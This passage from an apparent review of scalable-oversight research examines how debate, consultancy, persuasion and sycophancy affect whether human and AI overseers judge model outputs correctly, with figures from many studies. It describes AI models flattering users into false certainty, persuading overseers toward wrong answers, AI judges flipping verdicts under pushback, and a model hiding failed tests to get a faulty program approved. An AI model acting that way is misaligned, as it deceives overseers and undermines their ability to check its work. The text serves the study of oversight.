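When the models agreed unanimously, the probabilities they reported still helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The researchers averaged these probabilities and kept every answer whose average was high enough, using a threshold set on similar questions with known answers. If more than one answer remained, they would refer the question to a person. This method flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which flagged any question where the leading answer's average probability was below 95%, did almost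 as well, at 79.4% and 26.8%. The simpler rule needs no questions with known answers because its cutoff was fixed in advance. The first method does need them, but if they are typical of the new questions, the answers it keeps will include the right one at least 95% of the time on average. In law, however, the first method let the models settle only 6.2% of questions without a person.

### An unequal pair

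An overseer and a model can't outvote each other, so they lack the main source of improvement in groups of copies. They also start with different beliefs, so the martingale result doesn't apply to each of them separately. Suppose six of the ten balls in the overseer's urn represent the right answer, as do eight of the ten in the model's. Each adds one ball for each of the two announcements, and on average 1.4 of those balls are right. The overseer's expected share of right balls rises from 60% to 61.7%, while the model's falls from 80% to 78.3%. Choi and colleagues show that the average of the two shares, here 70%, is still a martingale if everyone hears everyone and starts with the same number of balls.

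In this setup, the overseer gains exactly as much accuracy as the AI model loses. After many rounds both are at 70% on average, so the overseer would have done better to adopt the model's first answer. If only the overseer revises, it can approach 80%, which is no better than copying that answer. The pair can do better than the model alone only if the overseer moves the model when the overseer is right and resists it when the model is wrong. Reasons the overseer can check might make this possible, as might confidence that tracks accuracy, but counting or averaging opinions can't, regardless of the number of rounds.

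The overseer can still use voting by asking the model for five separate answers before any conversation and taking the most common one. This raised Llama's accuracy in the table from 62.0% to 72.4%, and a conversation with the model has to beat that figure to be worth having. But separate answers from one model often share the same error, which makes the vote wrong too. The overseer's own judgment is most useful on those questions, provided the overseer doesn't make the same mistake.

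## Persuasion and sycophancy over many rounds

An overseer and a model can end up agreeing on a wrong answer in two ways. The model may persuade the overseer to accept it. Or the overseer may already believe it, hear the model repeat it with a few supporting reasons, and mistake this for independent confirmation.

An overseer could check which of these is happening by asking the same question in two new conversations, saying in one that the program looks safe and in the other that it looks faulty. A sycophantic model will tend to agree each time, while a model with a fixed aim will argue for the same answer in both. But a model with a fixed aim can also flatter the overseer to win agreement. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions and found that flattery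 was the strategy most closely associated with success.

### Persuading a judge who knows the method

An overseer who knows exactly how a model is trying to persuade it may still be unable to correct for this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this is true even of a perfectly rational listener. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted faces a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone.

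The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with a less precise investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

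The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This doesn't help, because 50% is the correct probability of guilt for the 60 people the investigation implicates. A judge who ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone would get 70 verdicts right out of 100. A judge who follows it convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 correct verdicts.

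The average squared error of the judge's probabilities falls from 0.21 to 0.15, so this exchange succeeded by the measure used in the calibration theorems. But the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than before.

More rounds of investigation wouldn't get the prosecutor past 60 convictions, because at least half of the people a rational judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are. A stricter standard helps more. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions, and only with an investigation precise enough to make about 97% of verdicts right.

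To get its program approved, a model could copy the prosecutor by choosing tests that every sound program passes and many faulty ones also pass. The faulty "/safedir" function passes the obvious tests, so a model could win approval for it by truthfully reporting those results. The model loses this option if the overseer chooses the tests.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the results of an investigation. But a model can run ten tests in private and mention only the three that passed, so a rational overseer would have to allow for what the model left out.

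### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

A sycophantic model needs no aim of its own to mislead someone. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user and a chatbot discussing a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations the right answer is always yes. Each round has four steps:

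1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in line with their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the right answer and a 40% chance of supporting the wrong one.
3. The chatbot makes one statement. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one makes whatever statement best supports the opinion the user has just given, true or not.
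4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The user starts at 50%. The chatbot's level of sycophancy is the chance that it responds sycophantically in any given round. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer at some point.

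Each statement multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the answer it supports. Three statements in a row for the wrong answer take the user's belief in it from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77%. To reach 99%, the user has to hear 12 more statements for the wrong answer than for the right one. An impartial chatbot has less than a 1% chance of ever producing such a lead, because most of the facts support the right answer.

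Sycophancy creates a feedback loop. A user who happens to lean toward the false view states it more often, hears more support for it, and leans further. Even at a sycophancy level of 10%, significantly more users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. At 100%, half did. At that level, the chatbot's statements contain no information about vaccines, and the user's first remark largely determines where the conversation ends up. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

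Another simulated chatbot sometimes made random statements instead of flattering ones. It also misled users, but less often at every level, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion. An overseer who doesn't reveal an opinion gets some of the same protection.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty less common, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. When the user states the wrong opinion, the chatbot needs only one of its two facts to support it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, although only 40% of facts point that way. With ten facts to choose from, the chance would be more than 99%, and there are far more than ten true and reassuring things to say about a long program.

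Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was while learning about vaccines. This greatly reduced the rate of false certainty. The rate still exceeded that for an impartial chatbot at sycophancy levels from 10% to 50%, then declined from 60% on because constant flattery is easy to notice. The effect also persisted when warned users talked to a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements. This chatbot misled them more often than one that could lie, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

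The warned user's remaining risk is small, though. Suppose a user discusses equal numbers of true and false claims and has correct assumptions about the chatbot. If this user ever becomes 99% sure that a claim is false, there is at most a 1% chance that it is true, so at most about 1% of conversations about true claims can ever lead to that much false certainty. For the warned user, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy they thought possible, so the rate at a particular level can be somewhat higher.

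The unwarned user lacks this protection because they wrongly assume the chatbot is impartial. The paper's title calls both users ideal, but most of the damage in the simulations comes from this mistaken assumption. The simulated users also can't look anything up or run a test, though an overseer often can.

Real users may not react to a warning as the simulated one did. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still sank deeper into false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. That fits the simulated feedback loop, but the researchers selected these people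 because they reported harm, and had no ordinary conversations for comparison. If chatbots flatter everyone this much, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm.

### AI judges under repeated pushback

An overseer that is a language model may itself be sycophantic, and a speaker may be able to change its verdict just by disagreeing. *Jagged Judges* tested this on nine leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models gave verdicts in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a person or an AI had written a text. The experimenters then pushed back for up to ten turns. Some challenges were fixed in advance and ranged from mild doubt to claims that others disagreed. In the adaptive version, another model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each turn.

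Fixed pushback changed 25% to 71% of the judges' verdicts, and an adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91%. Without pressure, the judges changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the experimenters repeated the question or altered irrelevant details.

The effect of fixed pushback varied greatly, and one kind changed only about 2% of verdicts on one task. The headline figures for adaptive persuaders count a verdict as changed if any one of three persuaders changed it. In a single conversation with an adaptive persuader, about half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn.

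Extra turns mattered more when the persuader had something new to say. Most kinds of fixed pushback had nearly all their effect in the first two turns, and even the most effective kind stopped changing more verdicts after about four. The adaptive persuader had changed only about 20% of verdicts after one turn, no more than most fixed pushback, but it kept changing more verdicts with every turn. A short test would therefore have missed most of its effect.

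The verdict format also affected how quickly judges changed their answers. Judges choosing between two verdicts mostly switched immediately or not at all, while those using a five-point scale shifted their ratings over several turns. The ratings looked much more stable after one turn, but by the tenth the adaptive persuader had changed 44.5% of them, compared with 54.5% of the two-way verdicts.

On tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the judges' changes under fixed pushback replaced a right answer with a wrong one, compared with 70% under the adaptive persuader. The adaptive persuader's changes were no worse than random revision if the judges were right 70% of the time at first, but it was misleading them if they were right only 60% of the time.

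A smaller experiment does give the initial accuracy. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini which of two responses to a prompt was better, for 100 prompts, and treated human preferences as the right answers. The models agreed with people on 68% of the labelled cases. When the experimenters challenged every verdict, the models gave up 45% of their right verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones. About 64% of the changes were from right to wrong, slightly fewer than the 68% expected if the models had changed verdicts at random, but accuracy would still have fallen from 68% to about 55%.

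Much of this damage comes from a design in which the challenger always opposes the judge's first verdict. *Jagged Judges* uses the same design. A judge who starts out right hears only arguments for the wrong answer. A model that argues for what it believes would mostly object when the judge is wrong. Suppose such a model is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent of the judge's, and, when challenged, the judge changes its verdict at the rates Dutta and Moharir found. The same judge's accuracy would then rise from 68% to about 80%.

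In another version, Dutta and Moharir chose at random which response to argue for, so about half the challenges supported the judge's own verdict. Judges changed only 19% of their verdicts, compared with 49% when every challenge opposed their verdict. They switched away from the response the challenger favoured about as often as they switched to it. The judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. When the experimenters simply asked them to reconsider, they changed none of 200 verdicts.

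Further challenges didn't always increase the share of changed verdicts. In a sequence of three, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39% after an appeal to authority, and 19% after an argument based on evidence, so some judges had evidently returned to their first verdict. The judges' stated confidence didn't indicate that their verdicts were unstable, since it was between 70% and 100% every time.

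*Jagged Judges* also deliberately used borderline items, which are unusually difficult. It repeated one safety task with 100 ordinary items, and fixed pushback changed 12% to 20% of those verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The adaptive persuader changed about 70% of verdicts on both sets. This is only one task, but it suggests that a persistent, adaptive persuader can overturn verdicts that look secure.

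The more of the nine judges that had agreed on an item before any pushback, the less likely its verdicts were to change. So separate opinions collected before a conversation starts are also a simple way to help predict which verdicts will change. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have resisted the pushback any better.

### More facts, less accurate facts

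Experiments show that conversations with AI can change people's opinions, mostly through facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

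Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The larger shift may not be due to the repeated exchanges themselves, because a seven-turn conversation also has room for much more material than a 200-word message.

The amount of factual material a model supplies does seem to affect how much it persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to use various strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra claim. Telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than one percentage point.

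However, the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Conversations using the most persuasive combinations of model and method contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation. The average conversation contained about six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

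The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling a model to make things up increased the number of false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. And once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. So when an overseer finds a model's case convincing because it is detailed, the detail may be a sign of lower accuracy.

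*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) separated the number of turns from the amount of text. It compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Four of the debaters were world champions. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly.

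The researchers then limited the AI to writing at human speed and length. Its advantage over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared, even though its conversations lasted about as many turns (6.4, compared with 6.5 without the limits). So at least in this experiment, the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in each turn. An overseer who imposed similar limits on a model would have a better chance of checking each claim before the next one arrived.

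These experiments don't show whether that would make verdicts more accurate. They measured how far people's political opinions moved, and there is no answer key for checking whether those opinions moved towards the truth.

### Persuading people of true and false answers

In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a language model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. When the model supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, a drop not detectably different from the standard version's. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did asking the model for short replies, which cut its text by about half. Only a version without evidence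 or reasoned counterarguments was clearly less effective.

The result for short replies is hard to reconcile with the debating experiment, where limiting AI to human speed and length cut its effect by 4.2 percentage points. That limit was much tighter and also slowed the model down, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that a few facts are enough to change a belief they directly contradict, while opinions on policy depend on many considerations.

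These conversations show that persuasion can correct people, but not that it corrects them more readily than it misleads them. If the conspiracy theories were false, every participant started out wrong and the model always argued for the truth, so the experiment did not test whether persuasion can mislead people who start out right. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that other research has used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

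Jones and colleagues tested both directions on questions with known answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's original answer, on a question the student had felt especially unsure about. About half of these original answers were correct.

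The model won 79% of these final conversations, including 76% of those where it argued for the right answer and 82% of those where it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students' average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. About 53% of the changes were corrupting, which is almost what random revision would produce.

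This result is much worse than in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, where almost nobody gave up a right answer. Unlike the people who wrote those arguments, GPT-4.5 was told to persuade and was allowed to say false things. The students also had little to go on for the questions they were least sure of, whereas someone who has solved the bat-and-ball problem can check the sum. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own position. An overseer with no firm view of its own is therefore unlikely to benefit from the truth being easier to defend.

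The students did learn something from the model's record. Those whose model had always been right gave way in 95% of the final conversations, compared with 61% for those whose model had been wrong four times in a row. Even 61% is higher than the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues estimated would have switched by chance, based on how unsure the students were. Most of the students whose model had been wrong four times realised that it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

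They could learn this much only because they saw the correct answers. Across the experiments, people given this feedback went along with the reliably right model 67% of the time and with the reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive. An overseer who never learns the right answers could work with a model for a long time and still not know whether to believe it.

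## Experiments that vary the exchange between overseer and model

If an overseer can't learn from experience whether to trust a model, a better-designed conversation might still lead to better verdicts. Researchers have let the overseer ask questions, added a critic or an opponent, and made the exchange longer or shorter. In nearly all the experiments described here, the models stay the same and learn nothing from the verdicts.

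Few of these experiments vary only the number of rounds. Most compare one kind of exchange with another, or compare verdicts before and after an exchange of fixed length. Either design can show that the exchange helped, but not whether the last round improved the verdict.

### Stories the judge could not read

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a sandwiching experiment in which people talked freely with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Kenton and colleagues compare this arrangement to open consultancy. The experiment can't show whether the longer conversations misled people.

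Also in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates on QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. People wrote the arguments and other people judged them. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one nor two turns of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with judges who saw only the quotations that debaters chose to reveal. Strong human debaters helped these judges, but GPT-4 debaters did not. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

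Debates between language models worked better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, which also used hidden stories. With stronger AI judges, accuracy in debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for judges who could read the story. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive consultant made them less accurate, because the consultant improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Kenton and colleagues report that extra rounds did not help on these questions, and neither did letting the judge ask questions.

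### Missing evidence and assigned answers

The results from these designs are hard to apply to a code reviewer, because the reviewer can see the whole program and talks to a model that gives its own answer.

When a judge can't see the story, a debater can raise the judge's accuracy by quoting the right sentence, without helping the judge to reason. Suppose the answer depends on one passage, and each round has a 30% chance of including it. A judge who has seen the passage is right 90% of the time, and a judge who hasn't can only guess between two answers. Accuracy would then be 62% after one round and 76% after three, and it would be the same with a search tool that found the passage equally often.

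Some of debate's early success probably came from giving judges information they lacked. On tasks that normally hide an article from the judge, every judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, even the weakest, did best when given the article. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

Extra rounds did not help Khan and colleagues' judges, which is odd because later rounds should have supplied more of the missing evidence. Perhaps the debaters quoted their best passages at the start. If so, hiding the text exaggerates the benefit of having a debate, but not the benefit of prolonging it.

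The other problem is that experimenters usually made the consultant defend a false answer half the time. A detailed breakdown in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o supplied arguments with sources over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

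The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. But the consultancy figure averages two very different results, since across the sessions judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one.

Now suppose that the consultant had been right 85% of the time and the judges had reacted in the same way. Their accuracy would have been 0.85 × 84% + 0.15 × 37%, or about 77%, which is higher than in debate. Consultancy would have drawn level with debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. (Someone who always agreed with the 85% consultant would of course have scored 85%.)

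These figures may slightly overstate how well consultancy works. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen the answer itself. They suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so its mistakes are harder to spot. When the answer is assigned, many of the false claims concern questions the model could easily have got right.

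The same experiments tested *open debate*, in which one model argues for its own answer and another has to oppose it. Judges noticed a wrong answer much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones. On tasks without a hidden text or images, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so there were about five right answers that judges could mistakenly reject for every wrong one they could catch. An overseer might still accept the extra rejections if approving a faulty program does far more harm than rejecting a sound one.

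### One round against three

Kenton and colleagues also ran the broadest direct test of extra rounds. Their nine tasks included reading, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. On tasks with no text hidden from the judges, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.

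The exchanges normally lasted three rounds. Cutting them to one did not significantly change accuracy in either debate or consultancy. In the usual format, both debaters speak at the same time, so a one-round debate has opening statements but no rebuttals.

The test could have missed small effects. With 128 questions per task, chance alone would typically shift a score of 70% by about four percentage points, so a real effect of that size could easily go unnoticed on one task, though less easily if it appeared on all nine. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that later rounds might matter more if models learned in training to use them to answer their opponents.

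More rounds can also make results worse. In *MADRAG* (2026), an AI judge graded essays after reading an exchange between an advocate and a sceptic. Adding a second round sharply reduced the quality of its scores. The paper suggests that longer debates are wordier and contain more contradictions for the judge to sort out. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) likewise reports that reviewing over several turns did not improve detection of planted errors, though it tested only Claude Opus 4.6 and did not compare it with human reviewers.

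*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an exception from a training experiment, in which a third speech helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one. A judge that can't solve the problem alone has more to gain from the debaters' work. However, Gemma 7B was also a weak judge and did not benefit from debate, so extra rounds may help only judges that need help but can still follow the debaters' arguments.

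### A critic who is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues avoided both design problems by letting judges see the whole task and the proposed solution, and by never making a model defend an answer it disagreed with. One model, the *proposer*, solved a problem and argued for its solution, and the judge had to decide whether the solution was right. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. In open consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

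The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver works out a hidden rule and applies it to a grid. The experimenters scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which is hard to raise by approving everything. It combines the share of right solutions that the judge approves with the share of approvals that are correct, does the same for wrong solutions and rejections, and averages the two results. If 70% of solutions are right and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 41%.

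| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
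| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, and the small differences in the other two could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones. The consultant had mostly made judges more willing to approve solutions. A critic could give them a reason not to, such as an input on which the program fails.

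Adding a second independent consultant on the programming tasks did not close the gap with debate, so debate's advantage did not come only from producing more text. Simplifying the judge's instructions cut debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to learn from its critic.

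The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself rather than summarising what the others had said. In the gpt-oss pairing, this share fell from 82% to 31% once a critic had spoken, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this does not explain why a critic helped only in some cases. That advantage is of no use if the judge is already as good at checking as the critic.

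Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a trait with no connection to debate has a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful ones on top. In every pairing, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The successful pairings were also the most capable, which may be why they succeeded. Elasky and colleagues present the critic's advantage as a hypothesis that fits their results.

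When the critic helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so someone who knew that the critic was better could have used its verdicts directly and lost little. The judge's checks are useful mainly because an overseer with a new kind of problem usually doesn't know whether the critic is better.

The experimenters then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. Scores did not measurably change. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, so the rebuttals changed accuracy by at most about six points and probably by much less. In the other two pairings, neither version helped.

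Rebuttals should be most useful when a critic invents a bug and the proposer can show that it isn't there. These critics mostly made the opposite mistake of approving wrong solutions, which may have left the proposers little to rebut. The extra speeches might be more useful with a critic that raised more false alarms, like those McAleese and colleagues warn about.

For a single verdict on a program, it therefore seems to take less work to ask for one independent critique and check it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies its claims. They don't extend their result to training, where speeches that leave the verdict unchanged could still be useful.

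### People who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues' experiment involved people with strong views on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. Both groups became about seven percentage points more accurate after three rounds of debate. Consultancy lowered accuracy in the mainstream group from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised it among the sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%.

The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. About half of it exists because consultancy made them worse. Looking at the changes of verdict makes this clearer:

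| Mainstream judges | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Corrupting share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 15.5% of sessions | 8.6% | 36% |
| Consultancy | 15.4% of sessions | 22.9% | 60% |

Debate and consultancy corrected the same number of mistakes, but debate was better because it led fewer people away from a right answer. If people had changed their answers at random, about 64% of the changes in both cases would have been from right to wrong. The changes in debate were far better than random, while those in consultancy were only slightly better.

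Much of the damage in consultancy again comes from the answers consultants were assigned to argue for. Across both groups, judges abandoned about 85 right answers, and in 71 of those sessions the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. A consultant that was usually right would have had fewer chances to mislead judges in this way.

People's stated probabilities were also more accurate after debate, with an average squared error of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

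In debate, AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions. COVID-19 is widely discussed, so the AI judges' training data may have included some of the answers.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten less familiar topics, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. People gave a verdict before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) to 57.6% (53 of 92).

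Some of that rise may have come from people changing their answers at random, which tends to improve a group's accuracy when it starts below 50%. But random changes can't take the group above 50% if no more than half of its members change their answers, so the debate probably helped. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

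The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Starting accuracy explains part of the contrast with people. To avoid lowering accuracy that starts at 85%, an exchange has to be almost six times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to corrupt a right one, whereas at 41% it can be somewhat more likely to corrupt a right verdict than to correct a wrong one.

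Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges either true or false background beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's still did not improve. So the choice of judge matters as well as its starting accuracy. However, the judges were instructed to hold their beliefs, and may have been following those instructions when they did not change them.

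After reading a debate, some of the human judges discussed the question in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus, with accuracy falling from 49.0% to 44.0% in groups of three. Counting the judges' votes after the debate instead avoided that loss.

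Judges who were more confident after a debate were still more likely to be right. Of all the judges who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% answered correctly, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. An overseer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to check further, though about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

### Talking to one model

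In a third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people either talked to a language model or received a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options. The final question was always one the person had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. People gave up the right answer 42% of the time after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

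This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra rounds, because the hint contained no reasons. A single paragraph of argument might have done as much damage as a conversation. In their second experiment, longer conversations were slightly less likely to persuade people, perhaps because people who weren't convinced kept talking.

Conversation could also correct people's mistakes. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the model had any track record, people mostly discussed questions they felt sure about. When the model disagreed with them, they ended up with its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. At those rates, an overseer who starts at 50% accuracy and whose model always disagrees would rise to about 64%, while one who starts at 80% would fall to about 51%.

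The content of a model's suggestions can matter more than having another round of them. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), 50 people estimated how many shapes of a certain kind were in a cluttered picture. They saw it for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers. An AI assistant that had analysed a noisy version then offered its own set of possible answers. The people saw the picture again for half a second, revised their range, received another set from the assistant and gave a final answer.

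With one version of the assistant, people whose first range contained the true number later dropped it 5.1% of the time when the assistant's sets included that number and 35.3% of the time when the sets left it out. With another version, people whose first range missed the true number recovered it 35.8% of the time when the assistant included it and 6.4% of the time when the assistant didn't. The rates of correction and corruption in the two-round exchange therefore depended heavily on the quality of the suggestions.

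Noorani and colleagues use this to limit the harm. After each case, their method compares the assistant's sets with the true answer. If the assistant has too often left out a right answer that the person had, the method makes later sets more inclusive. The long-run error rate then stays close to a chosen limit, whatever the people do. Like the calibration protocols, the method needs the right answer after each case. Because people also saw the picture twice, some of the corrections may have come from the second look.

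### Looking for the point in dispute

In a debate, a weak judge has to choose between two strong models, which it may be unable to do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the models try to resolve their disagreement themselves first.

Two different models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns. For the file function, the crux might be whether "/safedir-private" passes the comparison, which is much easier to check than whether the program is safe.

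Jiang and colleagues tried this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other fields. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two models got right at first. The judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

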